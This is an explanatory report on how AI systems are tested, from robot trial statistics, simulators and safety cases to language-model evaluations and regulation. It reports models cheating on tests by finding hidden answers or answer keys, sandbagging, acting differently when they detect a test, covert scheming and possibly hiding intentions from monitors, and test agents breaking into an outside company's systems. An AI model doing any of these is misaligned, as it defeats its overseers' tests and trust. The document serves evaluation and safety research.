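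With a stake of 0.5, the score grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. Eight such wins without a loss would be enough. Partial credit helps because trials in which both succeed or both fail would otherwise leave the score unchanged. With it, if both fail but the new policy gets further by a quarter of the task, the score rises by an eighth.

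The researchers applied this method to the Toyota team's records of 500 trials on the five hardest tasks. It would have needed 286 of those trials, compared with 376 for a leading sequential test that counts only success and failure. An older method that also accepts partial credit would have needed slightly fewer, 260, so most of the reduction on these tasks came from the scoring. Partial credit measures progress on a task, but a buyer may care only about whether the robot finishes it. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a policy nearly closed a laptop lid in 24 of 25 trials but finished the job in only seven.

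Early stopping saves the most trials when one policy is much better than the other. In Snyder, Hancock and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had trained for longer folded a towel in 92 per cent of attempts, against 56 per cent for an earlier version. Their sequential test detected the difference after about 20 trials of each instead of 50. But when two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 per cent of attempts, the test did not detect a difference after 100 trials of each. A conventional test would need roughly 500 trials of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

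Both methods also assume that trials are independent and are run under the same conditions. Neither corrects for a gripper that loosens during the experiment, or an operator who learns to place the carrot where the robot tends to succeed.

### Sharing trials between laboratories

A laboratory can run thousands of trials and still learn only how a robot behaves in that laboratory. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested policies at seven universities with the same kind of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two unnamed policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, and recorded which did better. Software combined 612 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

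To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 runs in all. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched the one from all the runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours the new method somewhat, because the paired runs are among the 4,284 and used the same tasks, but it is still good evidence that a small set of fixed tasks can rank general-purpose policies badly. The evaluators vary the lighting, objects and camera angles all at once, which makes it harder to find out why a policy failed. The researchers did not test what would happen if an evaluator submitted misleading scores.

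Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to four kinds of robot and 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons of eight AI systems on tasks the systems had not been specifically trained for. No system succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any of six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate was 31 per cent on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4 per cent on those they rated hardest.

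The same study also tested five policies after training each on 100 demonstrations per task, which people had recorded with the same robot at the same site. The best policy averaged 84 per cent success on one robot arm and 94 per cent on a two-armed robot. Training may not explain the whole gap from 13 per cent, because the tasks also differ, but the gap shows how much a success rate can depend on the operating domain. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks even after this training.

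Results for one task or robot were also a poor guide to others. One policy opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder. Another never opened the drawer but placed the marker 22 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the policies' rankings on different robots was only 0.24. A buyer therefore can't assume that the best policy on one company's robot arm will be the best on another's.

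### Simulators that predict the ranking

In a talk summarised by Degen, the computer scientist Kerstin Eder compared formal proof, simulation and physical experiments by how realistic they are and how much of a system they can cover. She argued that developers need to combine them because each has shortcomings. *X2Real* (2026) points out that real trials include the sensor noise, delays and contact forces that a simulator may get wrong. But there are never enough robots to try every version of a policy, so several teams have built simulators to decide which versions to test on real robots, and have checked the simulators' rankings against real results.

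*RoboWorld* (2026) used a simulator that is a neural network trained to predict what the cameras will show next. It repeated the RoboArena procedure in this simulator with eight policies, using another AI model to score the results. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The test took the equivalent of 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks.

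A simulator's results can correlate highly with real ones even when its success rates are wrong. Suppose four policies succeed in 10, 40, 70 and 90 per cent of real trials, and in 30, 50, 75 and 95 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.997 and the policies are ranked correctly, but the worst policy's simulated success rate is three times its real one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Its researchers argue that the simulator is still useful for picking good candidates, which seems right, but a buyer who needs to know the failure rate needs real trials.

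Correlation can also hide mistakes between policies of similar quality, so *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a second measure. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the policies. Swapping two policies that succeed in 70 and 72 per cent of real trials therefore raises the measure only slightly, while swapping policies at 40 and 90 per cent raises it a lot.

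These checks are only as reliable as the real trials behind them. *PolaRiS* (2025) built six matching pairs of real and simulated scenes and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 trials per scene give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for one scene and 9 for all six combined. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared just three policies on one task in matching real and simulated scenes. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but the comparison would not reveal a subtle error. The researchers say that recreating all their simulated scenes with real objects and cameras would be very difficult, and that they built the simulator to avoid such work.

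Simulation can also underestimate how well a robot performs. In the Toyota team's study, two tasks went better on real robots than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely reason was that the simulator ended attempts too soon, while human operators let slow ones finish.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Many buyers first see a robot in a video or at a trade show. One successful run covers only that day's conditions and shows almost nothing about how often the robot succeeds, particularly when the company chooses which run to show. If a robot succeeds in only 10 per cent of attempts, a crew that films 20 attempts has an 88 per cent chance of recording at least one success.

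A video may show a robot controlled by a person rather than by its policy. To train the humanoid in Nguyen and colleagues' study, people wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled it remotely through each task. A video of one of those sessions might look much like a video of the robot working alone. Remote help is a legitimate way to run a service, as Waymo does with its assistants, but the buyer needs to know how much of it the robot received.

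A buyer can ask for four things, illustrated here with invented figures:

| What to ask for | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| The number of trials, including every failure | Three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent |
| The share of remote operation | A robot finished 96 of 100 jobs, but a person took over in 30 of those, so it finished 66 alone |
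| Every intervention, including emergency stops | A robot succeeded in "18 of 20" trials, but staff had stopped another five and left them out, so the rate was 72 per cent and not 90 |
| The conditions excluded | All the trials took place on a dry, level floor with nobody else in the room |

The buyer should also ask how the robot failed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to describe how their robots fail, and to report the test conditions, statistical analysis and several measures of performance besides the success rate. Two hospital robots might each complete 18 of 20 deliveries. If one fails by stopping in the corridor and calling for help, and the other by dropping a tray of medicines, the hospital has good reason to prefer the first.

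## Testing language models and agents that can recognise a test

A hospital delivery robot has one job, so testers can list the corridors it will use and count the trays it drops. A language model produces text in response to text and has no fixed job. In one afternoon, people may use the same model to summarise a contract, mark homework and ask about a lump in the neck. A developer can also turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it take many steps towards a goal.

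The operating domain of such a system is nearly open. Suppose a company checks 10,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous advice. As with the delivery robot's road crossings, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. If each of them had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 210,000 conversations with dangerous advice every week. The limit of 3 in 10,000 also assumes that the test conversations resemble what people will ask, and nobody can list everything they will ask.

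### Drawing out what a model can do

A model's results depend heavily on its instructions and on small changes of wording. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which testers got round a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense. In another study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

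A test result describes a model together with its instructions, tools and settings. This matters most when the score is low, because the tester may have phrased the task badly, left out a tool the model needed or stopped too early. Capability elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model performs best. A model may fail a task many times only because the tester has not found those conditions, even though a single success would be enough to show that it can do the task.

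Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to judge whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, and measured how much the choice of questions can affect the results. An earlier study had picked five questions that worked well for one model and used them for every other model. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that the fixed set had understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 in area under the curve. The 12 models in their main comparison differed by only 0.13 from worst to best, so a poor choice of questions could easily change their ranking.

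A model may also do worse in a test than it could, even when the tester has done everything right, so better questions won't necessarily fix the problem. Researchers call this underperformance sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has appeared in experiments.

### From a threat to a decision

Before a company releases a model, testers usually start from a particular threat or use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. One threat it considered was that the model could fully automate AI research. When METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had also considered "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself outside anyone's control.

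Nobody can test threats like these directly, so testers use tasks that stand in for them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A model that fails the easier tasks probably can't do research. Success is harder to interpret, because research also involves choosing problems and judging unclear results.

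The testers then decide which tools the model gets and how much effort it may spend. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. The second version matters because testers can mistake a refusal for an inability. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds in 20 per cent of independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts would be the fairer test if the threat is an attacker who can keep trying, but not if one failure would expose the attacker.

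METR scores a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR estimates the horizon from how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model completed 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, its horizon would be four hours.

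A score does not show how a model got it, so testers also read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. A transcript may show that a run failed because a tool was broken, or succeeded because the model used a loophole. OpenAI gave METR access to a model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer.

Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025 for deciding how to act on test results. These frameworks generally link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs specified safeguards, and if it reaches "Critical", the company must halt development until it has stronger ones. Unlike aviation standards, these frameworks rarely set a numerical limit on risk.

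A test can change how a company releases a model even if it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach requires evidence that a model is safe before a company can leave the safeguards out, which seems sensible when a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

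### Three results from one evaluation

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested using its standard agent software.

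| How METR counted detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. To see how this can happen, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent if the tester discards those five tasks. Only the 40 and 70 per cent rates could put the model's 50 per cent horizon anywhere near that task length.

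None of the three rules measures the model's ability exactly. Counting cheating as failure probably understates it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loophole. But any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

Discarding the runs can make a model look too capable, because it may be more likely to cheat on tasks that it can't otherwise solve, and those tasks then drop out of the results. It also left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

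METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but benchmarks can be faulty, and a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is one of the things a pre-release test should detect.

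METR also thinks that the wording of the task and the general instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A company could lower the rate in its tests by adding a sentence that forbids loopholes, but the result may not apply when customers leave that sentence out.

### When the agent can reach beyond the test

A model can also use its tools to find a test's answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, from a test of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The model wrote that the questions were oddly specific and suggested that they came from a benchmark. It then identified BrowseComp, located the answer key and used it, so its score did not measure only the research ability that BrowseComp was designed to test.

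An agent with access to the internet or a company's network can affect real systems during a test. Testers can put a fence around a robot arm, and they need to contain a software agent too, by limiting what it can reach and change, watching what it does and being able to stop it. The containment itself needs testing, just as an emergency stop does.

Testing an agent in a sealed environment is safer but less realistic. The agent may find that familiar websites are missing or that every account belongs to an invented company. It could recognise from these differences that it is in a test, which may make its behaviour less informative about how it would act in real use.

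### Telling a test from real use

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model can tell a test from ordinary use, states that it is being tested, or behaves differently because of the test. These don't have to occur together. For example, a model may accurately classify conversations as tests or ordinary use when asked, but never mention a test otherwise. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

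Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. The models' scores, measured as area under the curve, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 89 per cent of the time. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest of those tested.

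These scores measure how well the models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly, which the researchers could not check. The choice of real conversations affects the scores too, because all the judging models rated conversations as more like real use when Claude models had written them.

Smaller models are worse at recognising a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, whose numerical settings anyone can download, on 500 chat transcripts. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the human score from an earlier study, which they give as 0.819 and another paper gives as about 0.92. Training models to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times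 larger raised it by about 0.07.

### Recognition or a reaction to format?

A model might classify a test correctly only because tests look different from ordinary use. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, and few people write to a chatbot like that. Similarly, a network can learn to recognise the hospital's portable X-ray machine instead of the disease.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined whether a probe was detecting tests or only their format. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network while the network processes text. After training on benchmark questions and ordinary chat, the probe labelled 98.8 per cent of benchmark questions as tests. But it also labelled 94.5 per cent of real users' requests as tests after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting the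 requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the layout.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It mislabelled only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests, which suggests that the network contains some information about purpose. But it also classified every prompt from two well-known collections of safety tests as real use, so it may have learned to tell its training data sets apart rather than to recognise tests in general. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

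Nayan and colleagues asked 32 of their models to classify the same four kinds of prompt. The best score was 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, which is close to chance, so most of its apparent awareness had probably been a reaction to format. No comparable result exists for the larger models that Li and colleagues tested, and those models' higher scores may also be partly a reaction to format.

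A model's reaction to format can make a test result misleading even if nothing in the network represents "this is a test". For example, the model may refuse a harmful request laid out as a benchmark question but answer the same request in a casual message. The remedy depends on whether the model is reacting to the format or recognising the test, because a tester can easily change the layout but may not know what other clues the model uses.

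### What models state and what they represent

Models do not always write that they are in a test when they recognise one, so testers cannot find every affected run by reading the transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models wrote with their internal signals.

For the internal signal, they took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair referred to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the network, they subtracted the numbers for the evaluator prompt from those for the real-user prompt, and averaged the differences over the 16 pairs. The result is a direction, v. If a(x) is the list of numbers for a new prompt x, its score is

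s(x) = a(x) · v/‖v‖,

which measures how far the prompt lies towards "real user". In every model, the score from the best layer separated real conversations from prompts in a test of honesty, with an area under the curve above 0.7. Picking the best of many layers probably flatters this figure, and the two sets of prompts also differ in format. A random direction did not separate them in the same way, though.

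The models hardly ever mentioned a test. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts from the honesty test three times on each model, and another AI model scored the outputs for signs of test awareness, from 0 (none) to 3. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs scored 0, and most of the rest showed only weak or ambiguous signs. The internal score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction.

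Stronger models may mention tests more often, but they still seem to recognise many without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI later advised against using. It found them in 16 per cent of runs in a test of destructive coding and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. These figures are not directly comparable because the tests and methods differ. But a tester who removes every run in which the model mentions a test should not assume that the remaining runs are unaffected.

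### Acting differently

Researchers have to alter a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether that awareness changes its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, did this in work on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. They trained models not to take covert actions, and the models took fewer. But the models also reasoned more about whether they were being tested, so the training might partly have taught them to behave well under observation.

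The researchers therefore changed the models' reasoning about tests. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the models acted covertly more often when this reasoning was suppressed and less often when it was introduced. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested caused some of the good behaviour. We can't tell from the direction of the effect how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use, where a model sees fewer signs of a test.

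Other experiments have given less clear results. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, with different introductions. With no introduction, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of requests on average. When told that a grader would assess the answer, they complied with 13.2 per cent, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But they complied with slightly fewer, 12.2 per cent, when told that the situation was real.

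Nayan and colleagues say that test results give an optimistic picture of how safely a model behaves in use. Their averages don't support this well, because the models complied about equally often whether the introduction mentioned a grader or a real situation. The experiment does show that introductions matter, since calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, though the average over all 35 models hardly changed.

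Here too, the results depended on the scoring method. When an AI judge scored the answers, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction differed significantly from the original requests, compared with only one when a program looked for keywords.

The same team also steered Llama 3.1, meaning that they changed the network's internal numbers while it was writing. The change they added was a direction like the one that Heidari and colleagues calculated. Steering towards "test" raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "real use" lowered it by the same amount. This is the opposite of what OpenAI and Apollo Research found for covert actions. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues mention, is that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

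A model's behaviour may also depend on what its reasoning identifies as the purpose of the test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests that tended to make it mention tests. It complied 57.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning stated that the user was testing its abilities, and 25.2 per cent of the time when its reasoning stated that the user was testing its safety.

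That comparison doesn't show that the stated purpose caused the difference, because whatever led the model to mention safety may also have led it to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to settle this by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but their paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. Even so, the observed gap is large enough that one overall rate of "evaluation awareness" is a poor guide to behaviour. Nayan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing six measures across their models and finding a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least affected by the introductions to harmful requests.

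### What a test result still supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues examine which safety claims survive if behaviour differs between tests and use. They define the difference as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in tests and P_D is how often it occurs in use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and the limit for use is 10 per cent. The model seems to pass. But if being in a test reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25 per cent.

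More test runs would measure the 5 per cent more precisely but would not reveal this. The tester needs to estimate ED, which requires comparable data from real use or something close to it, and there may be none before release.

When a model can recognise a test, the test is better at showing that the model can do something dangerous than at showing that it won't. If a model writes working attack software in a test, it can write it under those conditions, whatever it would do elsewhere. Claims about how often a model does something are weaker, and a claim that a rate stays below a limit can fail completely. Companies often need that last kind of claim to justify a release.

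Bengio and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the whole field. They found that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, which they call the evaluation gap. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Their evidence runs to the end of November 2025, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol the following summer fits their findings.

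The evaluation gap would exist even if no model could recognise a test, because some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest and nobody can anticipate every use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real use. A tester can take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. The question then has the spelling mistakes and missing context of an ordinary request. If the model behaves as it did on the benchmark, the tester has some evidence that the benchmark's format did not cause that behaviour.

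Li and colleagues found that some clues survive even when the model under test rewrites up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. The influence of the model that wrote the original is still visible. A tester also cannot use old conversations to study a request that nobody has yet made, or let an agent delete a real company's files to see whether it would. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no counterpart in real use.

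A realistic test can therefore show that a particular clue made no difference, but it can't show that the model had no other clues. Nayan and colleagues suggest running each request in two matched versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and reporting the difference. This gives an estimate of ED, but only for the clues the tester thought to vary.

### Looking inside the model

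Developers can also look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. If a probe reacts to every question in a safety test but to almost no real conversations, they have good reason to doubt the test. They can also use steering to weaken the signal and see whether the model behaves worse.

A weak signal is much less informative, because the probe may have measured the wrong thing. Devbunova's first probe responded to layout, and Heidari and colleagues' internal score hardly predicted what the models wrote. Steering can also damage the model. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths. Bengio and colleagues note that current methods for explaining networks rely on major simplifying assumptions, and that monitoring a model's internals for deception is not yet reliable.

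METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour fairly openly, because more serious problems would probably have been visible too. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

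A clean transcript could therefore come from a safer model or from one that hides more. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which from an ordinary test before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Releasing in stages and watching

A company can release a model to a small group, watch what happens and then widen access. This provides evidence from actual use, which no earlier test can. As with the robot's road crossings, a run without failures puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate only if later users resemble the early ones. The company must also be able to notice failures. Early users are often programmers and enthusiasts, so a company may learn little from them about how the model responds to a frightened teenager.

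Monitoring has to continue after a model is released. Companies can filter its inputs and outputs, and look for signs of misuse across conversations. Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards because none of them is reliable alone. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if both miss the same requests, for example because the same rewording gets past both, they still miss 10 per cent. People can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

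A staged release works best for failures that are frequent, visible and reversible. If the first serious failure could help someone make a weapon, waiting to observe it is not an acceptable test. A company also cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so the company has to rely on its pre-release tests.

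## Assembling the evidence and having it checked

A company deciding whether to release a system may have a score on held-out data, the results of a search for failures, a proof about a run-time monitor and results from a few weeks of trials. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument has to be defensible and that it applies to a given context. A safety case for a robot in one hospital therefore does not automatically cover its use in another.

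### A safety case for a hospital robot

Suppose a company's top claim is that its robot is acceptably safe to carry medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to six wards, along named corridors, at up to 2 miles an hour. If the hospital will accept at most one injury in 100,000 deliveries, a direct test would need about 300,000 deliveries without an injury to give 95 per cent confidence that the robot meets that limit. At 100 deliveries a day, that would take more than eight years.

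The company instead divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support separately. Each one rests on evidence and on assumptions, and engineers call a doubt that would undermine it a defeater. A short version, with invented results, might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does not injure people by running into them | The scanner missed a person in 1 test in 1,000, and the bumper failed to stop the robot in 1 in 1,000 | The scanner and the bumper fail independently | A person whom neither can detect |
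| It does not block emergencies | It moved aside in 300 trials with a hospital bed | Staff approach as they did in the trials | A bed coming round a blind corner |
| Medicines reach the right ward | No wrong delivery in 3,000 trips | Pharmacists load the right drawer | Two patients with the same name |
| Updates do no harm | The company reruns its tests after each update | The tests cover whatever the update changed | A new behaviour that no test covers |

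If the company is 95 per cent confident in each sub-claim, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent, because the 5 per cent doubts can add up. Even if all four are true, the top claim follows only if the list is complete, and this list doesn't cover battery fires.

The sub-claim about collisions looks strong. Suppose the robot meets a person in its path 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, and the bumper then fails one time in 1,000, the robot will hit someone and keep going in one of every million encounters, or about once every 14 years.

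But the company tested the robot only with standing people and wheelchair users. The scanner sweeps a flat beam 30 centimetres above the floor, and the lower edge of the bumper is at the same height. A patient who has fainted in the corridor lies below both. If one encounter in 100,000 is with someone on the floor, the robot will run into such a person about three times every four years, which is ten times the rate in the safety case.

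The evidence in the table is still true, and the scanner does find 999 of 1,000 standing people. But the assumption that let the company multiply two small numbers was wrong. The company could add a second scanner near the floor and test it with a dummy lying down. It could also narrow the top claim to corridors that patients don't use, although a nurse could still faint there.

### Looking for doubts

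Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers hazard analysis that starts from the question of how the system could hurt someone.

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had generally assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. These findings fit Leveson's objection well, but they don't show that safety cases work worse than the alternatives, because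 people can also do a hazard analysis carelessly.

Defenders of safety cases have responded by making the search for doubts part of the method. The people writing a case list possible defeaters, or reasons to doubt, for each claim, and someone else tries to add to the list. The wording of the reviewer's task probably matters. A nurse may check the arithmetic if the company asks her whether the robot's safety case is sound, but she may think straight away of a patient on the floor if it asks her whom the robot might fail to notice.

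UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a company that follows it to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine the case. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls for the company to consider, which makes it harder to overlook one. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate, so the assessor judges whether the company's argument is complete and well supported.

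UL 4600 also requires measured indicators that show whether the claims remain true after release. The hospital robot's scanner is expected to miss about 73 people a year, so the bumper should touch someone about 1.4 times a week. If the hospital counts five touches a week, the claim about the scanner is wrong, and the hospital can find this out before anyone is hurt. But each indicator tests only the claim it is attached to, and this count would not reveal the danger to a fallen patient, because the bumper passes over him.

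Waymo has published its criteria for deciding whether a new software release is ready. They include the predicted risk of collisions, tests of collision avoidance, and compliance with traffic rules. Senior staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has not published all its numerical limits, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly a release passed. The criterion on traffic rules also did not prevent the trouble with school buses, so its tests either left out the conflict that caused the trouble or gave that conflict too little weight.

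### What the main regimes ask for

Regulators and standards bodies can demand evidence of performance, such as an error rate on new patients. They can also demand a documented process, such as a record of how the company chose those patients. The main regimes in late 2026 differ in how they combine the two:

| Regime | What the developer provides | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, with an argument that the evidence supports them | Process and argument |
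| ISO/IEC TS 42119, for testing AI | No fixed set of evidence, because the series mainly offers guidance | Process |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | A defined operating domain, data that represent it, and measured performance | Both |
| US medical-device rules on pre-approved changes | Planned changes, with a test and a pass mark for each | Performance |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management, data controls, technical documents, logs and human oversight | Mostly process |

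ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to extend its vehicle standards to learned components, but carmakers still have to choose and defend their own performance limits. The ISO/IEC TS 42119 series is looser. Its third part covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and ISO/IEC state in the draft that it does not specify a single approach for all AI systems. A company could follow such guidance carefully and still have a system that performs badly.

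The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers must show that their data represent the operating domain, and they must estimate how well measured performance will carry over to new cases. These requirements address the main weakness of held-out data, though the estimate still depends on whether developers have described the domain correctly.

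In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes each change, how it will test the changed device and what result the device must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. A company that wants to retrain a sepsis model can therefore agree on the test with the FDA before it knows the result.

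The wording of the pass mark can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent, and the retrained model finds 460 of 500 ill patients, or 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at 89.6 per cent. The model passes if the pass mark applies to the score, but fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval.

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems but sets no general numerical minimum. Many providers can assess their own compliance. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

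None of these demands would guarantee the fallen patient's safety. A robot can reach any pass mark for detecting people and still miss someone lying on the floor, if everyone in the test was standing. A duty to document how the test data represent the operating domain gives engineers a reason to ask who is missing from the data, but they can fill in the document without asking. Someone with both the test results and the record of how the company chose the tests has the best chance of noticing the gap.

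### Safety cases before training continues

Developers of the most advanced language models have only recently begun to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI adopted the idea for training in September 2026, two months after its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

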